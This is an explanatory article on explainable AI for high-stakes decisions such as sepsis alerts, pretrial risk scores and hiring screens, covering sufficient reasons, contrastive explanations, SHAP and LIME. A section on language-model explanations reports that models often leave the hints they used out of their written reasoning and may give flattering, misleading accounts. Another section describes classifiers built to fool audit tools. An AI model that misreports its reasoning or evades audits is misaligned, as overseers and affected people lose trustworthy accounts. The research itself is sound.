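# Explaining AI in high-stakes decisions: what can be ignored and what must be explained

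## Decision systems, the people around them and the questions they ask

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on how to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. It matters most for high-stakes decisions, which can seriously affect a person's health, liberty or livelihood. Hospitals use models to identify patients who may be developing a dangerous infection, many US courts consult a risk score before they release or detain a defendant, and employers use software to sort job applications. The decision-maker is the person or body that makes the decision and answers for it, such as the doctor, judge or recruiter. The decision subject is the person the decision is about, such as the patient, defendant or applicant.

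A model used in a high-stakes decision can process more information in a second than the decision-maker could read in a day. Nobody can check all of it, and much of it may not need checking. It is hard to say which parts the decision-maker can ignore and which parts someone has to explain, to whom and in what form.

### From data to decision

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, sells hospitals a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) cites Epic's count of 731 hospitals using the second version of this model in August 2025.

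The data come from the patient's record. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments, medication and procedures among the inputs. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) count 66 features, which the developers derived from 900 candidate variables. The model consists of gradient-boosted trees, which are many small decision trees that each correct some of the error left by the earlier ones. Their outputs add up to one number. Every 15 minutes, the model produces a new score from 0 to 100 for every patient. A higher score means a higher risk, but the score is not a probability. When it crosses a threshold, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treating for sepsis, and the clinician decides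 whether to do so.

People make choices at each of these steps. Somebody had to define sepsis before a model could learn to predict it. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection when staff ordered a culture of body fluid and gave antibiotics within a set period, so the outcome partly reflects what staff did. Each health system also picks its own threshold. At the four systems in the study, the score that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at the University of Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, and at those scores only 13 to 26 per cent of the flagged visits involved sepsis. Low figures are expected when a condition is rare. Of every 1,000 Michigan visits in the analysis, about 41 involved sepsis. The threshold flagged about 25 of those, along with some 163 of the 959 visits without sepsis, so only about 25 of the 188 flagged visits involved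 sepsis.

A pretrial risk score follows the same steps, starting with facts such as the defendant's age, current charge, earlier convictions and missed court dates. A statistical model fitted to past defendants turns these facts into a number that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a hearing or be arrested again if released. Cut-off points sort the numbers into bands such as low, medium and high, and a judge sees the band when making the decision. The defence can dispute the facts or their interpretation at the hearing and can ask a court to review the result.

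A CV screening system compares each application with the job description, computes a match score and ranks the applicants. The recruiter may then read only the applications above a threshold. This threshold has a larger effect than the one in the hospital, where a clinician still sees the patients without an alert. An applicant below the threshold may never have their application read by a person and may not know that a model was involved, which leaves them little to appeal against. A sepsis alert has no formal appeal either, but the clinician can dismiss it immediately.

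A model forms a sociotechnical system with the people, rules, data and procedures that turn its output into a decision. *Charting the Sociotechnical Gap in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Saha and colleagues, 2023) applies the term to explainable AI in general, on the grounds that its technical components always sit inside a social environment. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019) describes in detail one such system, built around Sepsis Watch, a sepsis tool that uses deep learning (a neural network with many layers). The paper covers the model, the web application and the data pipeline, as well as the human work of fitting the tool into clinical practice.

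Those surroundings can change how well a model works. Tuttle and colleagues ran Epic's model on 31,951 hospital stays in and around Boston and measured how well its score at a given moment separated patients who would develop sepsis within eight hours from those who would not. The model scored 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for some hours to reduce the burden on staff. When the researchers simulated an eight-hour mute, the score fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later, correct ones. The study covers one hospital group and a version of the model without local tuning, so the results may not apply elsewhere. Still, an explanation of the 66 features would not have revealed the problem, because it lay in the muting rule.

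### Who asks, and what for

Hind, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *TED*, distinguish four groups of people who want explanations from an AI system, and Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, identify nearly the same four. One of these groups, decision-makers, want to know whether to rely on the output in the current case, and perhaps to learn something for the next one. They know their own field well but very little about machine learning. Hind and colleagues expect them to want explanations in the terms of their profession and to have limited patience with complicated ones.

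Decision subjects ask whether the system treated them fairly and what they could change to get a different result. Dhar and colleagues add that subjects may want to contest the decision. Subjects need the plainest language because they may know neither the profession nor the technology. Auditors, regulators and courts are often less interested in one case than in whether the overall process and the training data are fair and whether the system follows the rules. Developers want to find and fix faults, so a detailed account of the model's internals is useful to them even if nobody else could understand it. One person can hold several of these roles, as when a developer audits a model.

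An explanation that serves one purpose may be useless for another. A chart of how a neural network's layers respond to an input may help an engineer find a bug, but a defendant can do nothing with it. The giver and receiver of an explanation may also have different goals. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of philosophical and psychological research on explanation, Miller (2017) points out that the giver may want trust while the receiver wants understanding, and that a less accurate account may then serve the giver better. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) warn that an institution could therefore choose explanations that discourage people from contesting a decision. So a recipient's satisfaction is weak evidence that an explanation is good.

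### Opacity, interpretable models and post hoc explanations

A model is opaque when people cannot follow the reasons for a particular output, because the model is too complex or because someone keeps it secret. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, stresses that opacity is a relation between a system and a person. He starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. These are roughly everything about the process that bears on what the person may justifiably believe. The same model can therefore be opaque to a patient and clear to its maker.

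Opacity usually comes from secrecy, lack of expertise or complexity. Disclosure removes secrecy, and teaching or translation helps a person who has the formula but cannot read it. Neither helps much when the calculation is too large for anyone to survey. Müller calls opacity shallow when the institution could find out the reasons and give them, standard when the experts do not know them either, and deep when no expert could possibly find them out.

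Epic's two sepsis models illustrate how the sources combine. The first version was a form of logistic regression, which in outline computes

log-odds of sepsis = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

where each x is a fact about the patient and each b is a fixed weight. Anyone who has the weights can work out how much each fact added. An outsider without them faces secrecy and nothing deeper. The second version adds up the outputs of many trees, in which the effect of one laboratory value may depend on several others. Publishing it in full would end the secrecy and leave a good deal of the opacity.

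An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. A regression with ten inputs qualifies but one with ten thousand does not, so the type of formula alone does not determine whether a model is interpretable. Mittelstadt and colleagues distinguish three things a person might understand: how the entire model works, what its individual components mean, and how the algorithm that trained it works. A data scientist can understand the training algorithm thoroughly and still not know why the model gave a particular patient a score of 41.

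For opaque models, the usual substitute is a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the output. LIME, a widely used method, switches features of the case on and off, records how the model's output changes, and fits a weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to variants that resemble the original case. The weights in this sum serve as the explanation. Their value depends on faithfulness, which is how well an explanation describes what actually produced the output.

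Mittelstadt and colleagues give two reasons why a weighted sum can fall short as an explanation. First, a feature's importance can vary with the size of the change. Suppose someone thinks a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. Learning that it has three wings changes nothing, since a bee can lose one, but learning that it has two suggests a fly. Second, one feature's importance can depend on another. To conclude that the creature is a spider, the person would need to learn both that it has eight legs and that it has no wings. One fixed weight per feature can't express either pattern. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that such approximations can be very useful to an expert who knows where they are inaccurate, but they worry about lay recipients, who usually have no way of knowing.

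Hind and colleagues instead ask the people who prepare the training data to attach a reason to each example, so that a cancer patient's record comes with a recommended treatment and an expert's explanation for it. The model then learns to output both. The resulting reasons are in the language of the field, as intended. But each reason is a prediction of what an expert would have said, and the method does not guarantee that it describes how the model selected the treatment. This makes it close to a justification, which gives reasons that show a decision, or the use of a model, to be acceptable, whether or not they describe the computation. Müller argues that people who ask "why?" after a computer has turned down their credit application want a justification as well as causes.

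Some features also cannot be switched off by deleting them. A method can delete a word from a text, but a loan applicant always has some salary. To measure the importance of salary, the method has to compare the real figure with another one, and the result depends on which figure it uses. Mittelstadt and colleagues ask, "the contribution compared to what?" Philosophers had met the same problem long before, when they studied ordinary explanations.

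### "Why this rather than that?"

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen divided a why-question into three parts: the fact in question, a set of alternatives to it, and a standard for what counts as a relevant answer. Two people can use the same words to ask different questions because they have different alternatives in mind. Peter Lipton later called the two sides of the comparison the fact and the foil. He held that to explain why P happened rather than Q, one cites a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of the case where Q did not happen, and leaves out the causes that the two sides share.

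Miller brought this work to the attention of AI researchers with the example of a program that sorts pictures of small animals. The program can explain why it labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider" by citing the animal's six legs. It need not mention eyes, wings or stingers, although a full account of what makes something a beetle would include them. The contrast with "spider" makes the explanation much shorter because, as Lipton showed, a question whose only foil is "not P" requires all the causes of P.

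A hypothetical example is a 71-year-old woman on a ward who had bowel surgery two days ago. At 8 a.m. she has a fever and a sepsis score of 22. By 2 p.m. her blood pressure has dropped, a new blood test has found raised lactate (a possible sign that tissues are short of oxygen), and her score has risen to 41. The hospital's threshold is 35, so an alert appears.

| The doctor's question | Facts that answer it | Facts the doctor can ignore |
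|---|---|---|
| Why an alert at 2 p.m. rather than at 8 a.m.? | The drop in blood pressure and the lactate result | Her age, the surgery and the fever, which were the same at both times |
| Why an alert for her rather than for the 34-year-old in the next bed, whose record is otherwise the same? | Her age | Blood pressure, lactate and everything else the two share |
| Why sepsis rather than internal bleeding? | The fever and a steady haemoglobin level | Low blood pressure and raised lactate, which fit both conditions |
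| Why an alert rather than none at a score of 41? | The hospital's threshold of 35 | The details of her record, once the score is fixed |

Her age doesn't matter to the question about time but is decisive in the comparison with her neighbour, so no single list of "the important facts" in her case would serve every question about it. No explanation of the model can answer the question about bleeding, because the model outputs only a sepsis score. The doctor has to answer that question from medical knowledge.

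Some philosophers do not accept that all explanation works this way. Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, whose classification Miller reports, recognise contrasts between properties, between objects and between times (the upper three rows of the table), but hold that people sometimes ask only how a fact came about, typically from curiosity. David-Hillel Ruben doubts that causal explanations are inevitably contrastive and thinks that older theories could accommodate the contrast if they were. A weaker claim is enough for AI systems. People tend to ask for an explanation when something surprises them, and a surprised person usually expected something else. If the system is given that expectation, it can produce a short and relevant answer.

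In practice, people often leave the foil unstated. In Miller's example, Elizabeth opened the door because she was hot. That explanation answers someone who expected the door to stay shut, but not someone who wonders why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, since being hot would explain either action. An explanation tool that assumes the wrong foil likewise gives a true answer that doesn't address the person's question.

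### The questions users put to a system

According to *Questioning the AI* (2020), the computer scientists Brian Lim and Anind Dey gave members of the public scenarios with context-aware applications, programs that adapt to a user's circumstances, and collected the questions people asked. They sorted these into questions about the program's inputs and outputs, about how it works (why, how, why not, what else, what if), and about certainty and control. "Why not?" was a common question. *Questioning the AI* bases a bank of questions about machine learning on this and similar work.

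Three of Lim and Dey's question types correspond to the main forms of explanation for a single decision. Someone who asks why wants to know which facts led to the output. One precise answer is a sufficient reason, which is a minimal set of facts that guarantees the output whatever the other facts are. Someone who asks why not names the outcome they expected and wants to know which facts prevented it. Someone who asks what if supplies the change, for example by asking what the score would be if the lactate were normal. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) matches what-if questions with techniques that show how a prediction changes with an input. Some, such as partial dependence plots, average over many cases, while others trace the curve for one individual. A patient or applicant asking about their own case needs the individual curve, because the average may slope the other way.

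The remaining types still matter in practice. A judge may care more about where the data came from and how often such scores are wrong than about why a defendant scored high.

### Three places to draw the line

What a person may ignore can be decided in three places, one of which is the facts of the case. For example, a doctor who wants to know why an alert came in the afternoon can ignore the patient's age, and the tool that explains the alert can leave it out.

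Another is at the inner workings of the model. A hospital may ignore the trees and their arithmetic and check only how often the alerts are right. Whether a good track record justifies this is disputed, and the answer may depend on who is asking, since a developer who has to repair the model needs to know how it works.

What must be explained can also be defined as the model's role in the whole decision, including who chose the threshold, what else the decision-maker saw, and whether anyone could override the output and did. A rejected applicant may not need the details of a ranking formula but may care a lot about whether a person read the application. Some legal duties to explain cover this role.

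Deciding what an explanation can leave out in one setting does not settle what it can leave out in another. A patient's family can learn which test results set off an alert without learning about decision trees. Even with the complete formula for a risk score, a defence lawyer may still not know how much weight the judge gave the score.

People demand trustworthiness, comprehensibility and accountability from a decision system. Trustworthiness means that the system deserves the reliance people place on it. Comprehensibility means that the people who receive an explanation can understand it and use it for their own purposes. Accountability means that an identifiable person or body answers for the decision, can give reasons for it and must correct it if those reasons fail. A sepsis model with an excellent record might be trustworthy even if its formula is secret and nobody can understand it,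 while a clear explanation can make a bad model comprehensible without making it trustworthy.

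## Why explanations and the facts they let people ignore

A sufficient reason answers a why-question precisely, and it also shows which facts of the case people can ignore.

In a hypothetical example, a warehouse uses an automatic screen to decide whom to interview for forklift work. The screen invites an applicant if and only if she has a licence and either experience or a passed skills test. The form records career gaps, but the screen doesn't use them. The screen rejects one applicant who has a career gap and no licence, experience or passed skills test.

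### Sufficient reasons

Her missing licence guarantees the rejection, whatever the rest of her form contains. Her lack of both experience and a test also guarantees it, because a licence alone would not get her an invitation. So her rejection has two sufficient reasons, {licence} and {experience, test}.

The general definition covers any model f and any case v with the values v₁, v₂, …, vₙ. A set of features X guarantees the output if, for every possible case x,

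if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in X, then f(x) = f(v).

A set X is a sufficient reason if it guarantees the output and no smaller part of it does. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses this definition and calls such a set an abductive explanation. A sufficient reason is "smallest" in that it contains nothing superfluous, but it need not have the fewest members. For example, {experience, test} qualifies even though {licence} is shorter.

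Under this definition, "can be ignored" has two exact meanings. The first is that the applicant needs no other fact to confirm the rejection once she knows that her missing licence guaranteed it. This doesn't make her experience and the test unimportant, because together they form another sufficient reason. The second meaning applies to her career gap, which belongs to no sufficient reason. Researchers call such a feature irrelevant to the case, and she can ignore it completely when she asks why the screen rejected her.

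She can't tell from either reason what to do next. If she got only a licence, the screen would reject her again. A contrastive explanation consists of the facts that would have had to differ for her to pass, and researchers can derive it from the full list of sufficient reasons.

Even a model that people can read in full may show them facts they don't need. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2021) describes an ordered list of if-then rules for four yes-or-no features. The output is positive if features 1 and 2 are both present or if features 3 and 4 are. When every feature except 2 is present, the rule that applies mentions all four features, but having features 3 and 4 is enough to guarantee the output.

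If the output is a score, someone also has to decide what counts as the same output. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) treats two scores as the same if they differ by no more than a chosen amount. This choice affects how much an explanation can leave out. Suppose a patient has a sepsis score of 41 and the alert threshold is 35. Any set of facts that guarantees a score of exactly 41 also guarantees an alert, but a smaller set may be enough to guarantee the alert.

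The guarantee covers every combination of values, including combinations that never occur. Suppose the licensing body required the skills test, so that nobody could have a licence without it. The missing test alone would then guarantee a rejection. A program without this information would still report both experience and the test. Some versions of the method therefore accept background knowledge about which combinations are possible.

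### Finding a reason, and what it costs

*From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) describes the deletion algorithm, a standard way to find a sufficient reason. The algorithm relies on a solver, a program that either finds a case meeting certain conditions or proves that none exists.

1. Fix every feature at its value in the case.
2. Free one feature, and use the solver to find out whether the output can now change.
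3. If it can, fix the feature again. If it can't, leave the feature free.
4. Repeat this for each remaining feature. The features that are still fixed at the end form a sufficient reason.

For the rejected applicant, the algorithm might run as follows.

| Feature freed | Can the output change? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | No, because she has neither experience nor a test | Stays free |
| Experience | Yes, if she has a licence and experience | Fixed again |
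| Test | Yes, if she has a licence and a test | Fixed again |
| Career gap | No | Stays free |

This run gives {experience, test}. If the algorithm had tried to free the gap, the test and experience first, it would have freed all three and ended with {licence}. Whoever sets the order therefore influences which reason the applicant hears.

The algorithm needs one solver call per feature, so it would need 66 for Epic's second sepsis model. That number is manageable, but a single call can be very hard because it has to cover every possible value of the free features. Fast methods exist for decision trees. For ordered lists of rules, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva proved that finding even one sufficient reason is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every list. Their solver was still very efficient on the lists that people use in practice.

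Neural networks are harder. In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva put the limit of existing methods at about 20 ReLU units, simple computing elements in many networks. They weakened the guarantee so that the free features could vary only within a set distance of the original case. This let them explain aircraft collision avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units and five input features, although they allowed up to 4,800 seconds for a single solver call. If a call runs out of time, the algorithm can keep the feature it was testing. The final set still guarantees the output within that distance, but it may include unnecessary features.

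Such a result lets people ignore small changes in the remaining facts, but a large change could still alter the output. For complex models, Létoffé and colleagues take a different shortcut by checking whether a set of features determines the output across a sample of cases. This is fast, but the guarantee covers only those cases.

### SHAP scores

A sufficient reason doesn't show how much each fact in it mattered. Feature attribution methods instead give every feature a number. The best known, SHAP, builds on a method the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for dividing a joint gain or cost among several people.

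In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) illustrate Shapley's method with a shared taxi. If Alice calls the taxi, her ride costs $10 and Bob adds $10. If Bob calls it, his ride costs $15 and Alice adds $5, because she has the better customer rating. Each person's share is the average of what they add in the two orders, so Alice pays $7.50 and Bob pays $12.50.

SHAP applies the same calculation to the facts of a case. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in a set S have their actual values and the others vary. With n features, the score of feature i is

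φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is the change in the average output when i joins them.

For the warehouse screen, an invitation counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, and each feature is assumed to be independent of the others and present half the time. Half of all applicants have a licence and three quarters have experience or a test, so the average output is 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. If the applicant is known to lack a licence, the average falls to 0. If only the lack of experience is known, the average is 1/4, since the applicant would need both a licence and a test. The average is also 1/4 if only the lack of a test is known. If the applicant is known to lack both experience and a test, it is 0. The career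 gap never changes the average, so it scores 0 and can be left out of the table.

| Order in which the facts become known | Licence | Experience | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence, experience, test | −3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Licence, test, experience | −3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Experience, licence, test | −1/4 | −1/8 | 0 |
| Experience, test, licence | 0 | −1/8 | −1/4 |
| Test, licence, experience | −1/4 | 0 | −1/8 |
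| Test, experience, licence | 0 | −1/4 | −1/8 |
| **Average (SHAP score)** | **−5/24** | **−1/12** | **−1/12** |

A negative score means the fact lowered the output. The three scores add up to −3/8, which is the whole difference in output between the average applicant and this one.

The full calculation grows quickly with the number of features. With 66 features, each score is a sum over about 37 billion billion sets. Exact shortcuts exist for some kinds of model, but the software often has to estimate the scores from samples.

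### LIME and anchors

For the warehouse screen, LIME's weights depend on how much each altered version of the applicant's form counts. If all 16 possible versions count equally, the weights are 3/4 for a licence, 1/4 each for experience and the test, and 0 for the gap. But LIME counts versions more heavily the closer they are to her actual form. The closest differ from it in a single fact, and the screen rejects them all because no single addition is enough. As LIME concentrates more on these versions, every weight approaches zero, and the applicant might conclude that nothing on her form mattered.

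Babic and colleagues compare LIME to a straight line that touches a curve. The line fits well at one point and badly elsewhere, so the weights for one loan applicant may be wrong for the next. They regard both LIME and SHAP results as after-the-fact rationalisations, because each gives one way the features could have added up to the output without showing how the model works inside. This seems too harsh on SHAP, whose scores are true averages of the model's own outputs when computed in full. It is less clear whether those averages answer a why-question.

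Anchors, a method from the team behind LIME, produces a short if-then rule that gives the same output on nearly all the altered cases in a sample. The rule looks like a sufficient reason, but it does not guarantee the output. For example, the warehouse screen rejects three quarters of applicants who have no experience. If the method required only 70 per cent agreement, it could give "no experience" as the reason for a rejection, even though an inexperienced applicant with a licence and a test would get an invitation. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) note more generally in *Explainability is NOT a Game* that the rules from Anchors may be logically unsound.

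### The dispute over Shapley scores

On the warehouse screen, SHAP and sufficient reasons agree about what is irrelevant. SHAP gives the career gap a score of zero, and no sufficient reason includes it. Marques-Silva and Huang showed that the two methods can disagree. Their counterexample has four yes-or-no features and can be pictured as an alarm that sounds if the system is on and exactly one of three sensors has tripped. In the case to be explained, the system is on, no sensor has tripped, and the alarm is silent.

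The only sufficient reason for the silence is that none of the three sensors has tripped. The alarm would then be silent whether the system was on or off, so the switch is irrelevant. Yet the switch has the largest score in absolute size, at 0.172, while each sensor scores −0.120.

This happens because SHAP works with averages. The alarm sounds in 3 of the 16 possible combinations, and in 3 of the 8 with the system on, so learning that the system is on raises the expected output. SHAP attributes that rise to the switch. Marques-Silva and Huang reject the defence that the switch's positive sign hints that it didn't cause the silence. Their reason is that the switch plays no part in changing the output either.

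The opposite fault can occur with only two features. In an example from Létoffé and colleagues, the output is 1 whenever feature 1 is present. Without feature 1, the output is 3/2 if feature 2 is present and −1/2 if it is absent. When both are present, feature 1 guarantees the output but scores 0, because two effects cancel. Learning that feature 1 is present raises the average output from 3/4 to 1 if feature 2 is still unknown, but lowers it from 5/4 to 1 if feature 2 is already known to be present. Feature 2 scores 1/4, even though it makes no difference once feature 1 is present. Létoffé and colleagues constructed similar examples for models with continuous inputs and outputs.

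Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features, with 16 cases each, to see how common such faults are. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

| Fault | Functions with at least one affected case | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
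| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score of all | 1.90% | 0.16% |

These figures don't predict how often SHAP will mislead a doctor, because a trained model is not a random choice from all possible functions. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions with an arbitrary number of yes-or-no features, but it does not establish how such functions are distributed.

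*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects one possible defense of SHAP, that a score and a sufficient reason simply measure different things. It does so partly because advocates of Shapley scores had claimed that the scores capture any effect a feature has on the output. By that claim, features with equal influence would get equal scores, and features with no influence would get zero.

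The reply still has some merit. The alarm scores are correct as statements about averages, since a sound is more likely given that the system is on, but they don't explain why the alarm is silent now. A doctor or recruiter who sees a chart of ranked features could easily take the top one as the main reason for the output, which would be wrong in this example.

### Proposed repairs

In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) attribute SHAP's problems to the quantity it averages but keep Shapley's method. They replace the average output v(S) with a function that is 1 if the features in S guarantee the output and 0 otherwise. A feature then gets credit only in the orders where adding it makes the output guaranteed. Political scientists measure voting power the same way, by counting how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

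For the rejected applicant, the licence completes the guarantee in four of the six orders, and experience and the test each complete it in one, so their corrected scores are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. For the silent alarm, each sensor scores 1/3 and the switch scores 0.

*Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (Yu, Farr and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler measure, the share of sufficient reasons that contain the feature. The applicant has two sufficient reasons, and the licence, experience and the test each appear in one of them, so all three score 1/2. Yu and colleagues proved that this measure is #P-hard to compute, which is usually stronger evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness, so they developed an approximation algorithm that a user can stop at any time. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a study of which database records are responsible for the answer to a query, also suggests replacing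 SHAP with other measures derived from the Shapley value.

| Method | Licence | Experience | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | −5/24 | −1/12 | −1/12 | 0 |
| LIME, with all versions weighted equally | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Corrected Shapley score | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Share of sufficient reasons | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The signs differ because SHAP measures the effect of lacking a licence and LIME measures the effect of having one. The more important difference is that only one of the two repairs ranks the licence above experience, though the gap is irrelevant under both. The definition of a sufficient reason determines what the applicant can ignore, but the ranking of the remaining facts depends on what one chooses to count.

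### Disagreement and manipulation

Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP's rankings with those from the corrected scores on 11 standard datasets, giving both methods the same samples. They rated agreement on the top five features from 0 to 1, with most weight on the first three. Average agreement was 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers. On the Adult dataset of census records, it was 0.37 or 0.31, depending on whether the SHAP ranking took account of the scores' signs. On images of handwritten digits, it was practically zero.

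These results show that the choice of method can change which features a person sees first. They don't show which ranking is right, because the comparison uses the critics' own measure as its standard. An image also contains hundreds of pixels, many of them about equally important, so two reasonable methods could easily rank different pixels in the top five. An earlier paper that Marques-Silva co-wrote was more favourable to SHAP. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) found a strong correlation between SHAP's results and contrastive explanations.

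SHAP scores also depend on the comparison group. Suppose only one warehouse applicant in ten passes the skills test, while half still have a licence and half still have experience. The rejected applicant's SHAP scores then become −0.142 for the licence, −0.117 for experience and −0.017 for the test. Experience now counts about seven times as much as the test, although the screen treats them identically. Her sufficient reasons stay the same. A company could therefore play down the test by choosing the comparison data, without changing the screen or reporting a false number.

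A dishonest developer can fool LIME and SHAP because both rely on the model's outputs for artificial cases. Many of these cases look odd, such as a postcode paired with the wrong city. A model that detects them can discriminate against real applicants but produce unbiased outputs for the artificial ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built such classifiers. One used data from COMPAS, a US criminal risk score, and made racially biased predictions for real people while its explanations looked innocuous.

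A sufficient reason is harder to fake if the solver has access to the real model, because the reason must hold for both real and artificial cases. It can still mislead by omission. If a hiring screen rejects everyone without a licence and everyone over 55, a 60-year-old without a licence has two sufficient reasons for her rejection, and the employer could truthfully give her only the one about the licence. An auditor looking for discrimination would therefore need all the reasons, or a direct check of whether age appears in any of them.

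### Reasons that language models write

A language model can answer a question, such as whether a CV meets an employer's requirements, and then write out reasons for its answer. These reasons are fluent and address the case in ordinary language. But the model produces them in the same way as any other text, so they may not describe what determined the answer.

One test of faithfulness inserts a new fact into the question and records whether the model's decision changes and whether its explanation mentions the fact. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) requires an explanation to mention the inserted fact if and only if the fact changed the decision. Phi-CCT, which Siegel and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures the correlation between these two results across a whole dataset.

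Suppose a tester makes 100 insertions, of which 20 change the decision. The model mentions 15 of those 20, which looks good, but it also mentions 40 of the 80 that changed nothing. The correlation is

(15 × 40 − 5 × 40) / √(20 × 80 × 55 × 45) ≈ 0.20.

So a model can't score well just by mentioning everything.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked at the cases in which the model used the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

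*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a different test, in which other models predicted how a model would behave, with and without seeing its explanations. The explanations improved the predictions for every model in the study, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family gave more helpful explanations, but proprietary models showed no clear trend with size.

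The two findings are compatible, because an explanation can convey a model's general policy well enough to improve predictions and still leave out the hint that determined a particular answer. The omission may matter more to a person affected by a decision, because she is asking about one case.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives reasons to doubt both the explanations and the tests. It argues that asking for an explanation may affect the decision, and that a model may give a coherent but misleading account because of bias or a tendency to please the user. It also cites evidence that adding a harmless phrase such as "Please answer this question" can make a model less accurate. If so, a test that inserts text may affect the decision it is meant to examine.

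Single insertions have another weakness. Suppose, in the warehouse example, that a language model applies the screen's rule perfectly and a tester adds a licence to the rejected applicant's form. The model rejects her again and explains that she has a licence but neither experience nor a test. This explanation is accurate, but the insertion test counts it as unfaithful because it mentions an inserted fact that didn't change the outcome.

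*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* uses the same standard as a training signal, rewarding a model for mentioning an inserted fact exactly when the fact made a difference. A model could learn to do this for the kinds of facts it saw in training and remain unreliable about others. It could also learn to leave out the licence in the example above, even though mentioning it would help the applicant understand why it wasn't enough.

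## Why-not explanations and the facts that would have had to differ

The missing licence fully explains why the warehouse screen rejected the applicant, but she may also want to know why it didn't invite her. A contrastive explanation answers this question by giving a smallest set of facts that would have to be free to change for the model to give another output.

### Contrastive explanations

As before, v is the real case and f is the model. A set of features Y allows another output if there is at least one possible case x for which

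xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i outside Y, and f(x) ≠ f(v).

A set of facts Y is a contrastive explanation if changing only facts in Y can change the output, and no smaller part of Y is enough to do so. A sufficient reason guarantees the output in every case that shares certain facts, while a contrastive explanation requires just one case that has a different output and differs from the real one only in Y.

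The warehouse example is small enough to check by hand, leaving out the irrelevant career gap.

| Facts changed on the applicant's form | Result |
|---|---|
| Licence only | Rejected |
| Experience only, test only, or both | Rejected |
| Licence and experience | Invited |
| Licence and test | Invited |
| Licence, experience and test | Invited, but the set is larger than necessary |

Her contrastive explanations are therefore {licence, experience} and {licence, test}. What she can ignore depends on her question. The missing licence is enough to explain why she was rejected, but an explanation of why she wasn't invited must also mention experience or the test, because a licence alone would not have got her an invitation. She can ignore the career gap in both cases.

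### The duality theorem

In 2020, Ignatiev and colleagues proved that the full list of sufficient reasons and the full list of contrastive explanations determine each other. A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with every set in the collection. It is minimal if removing any member would leave it sharing nothing with at least one of those sets. Each sufficient reason is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

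The applicant's sufficient reasons are {licence} and {experience, test}. A set that hits both must contain the licence and at least one of the other two facts, so the minimal hitting sets are {licence, experience} and {licence, test}, which are her contrastive explanations. The same method recovers the sufficient reasons from the contrastive explanations. The licence hits both contrastive explanations by itself, and a set without it needs both experience and the test, so the minimal hitting sets are {licence} and {experience, test}.

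The theorem follows from the two definitions. A sufficient reason must share at least one fact with every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, someone could change the output by changing only the facts in a contrastive explanation, even though every fact in the sufficient reason was still in place to guarantee the original output. Conversely, any set that contains at least one fact from every contrastive explanation guarantees the output, because fixing those facts leaves no contrastive explanation entirely free to change.

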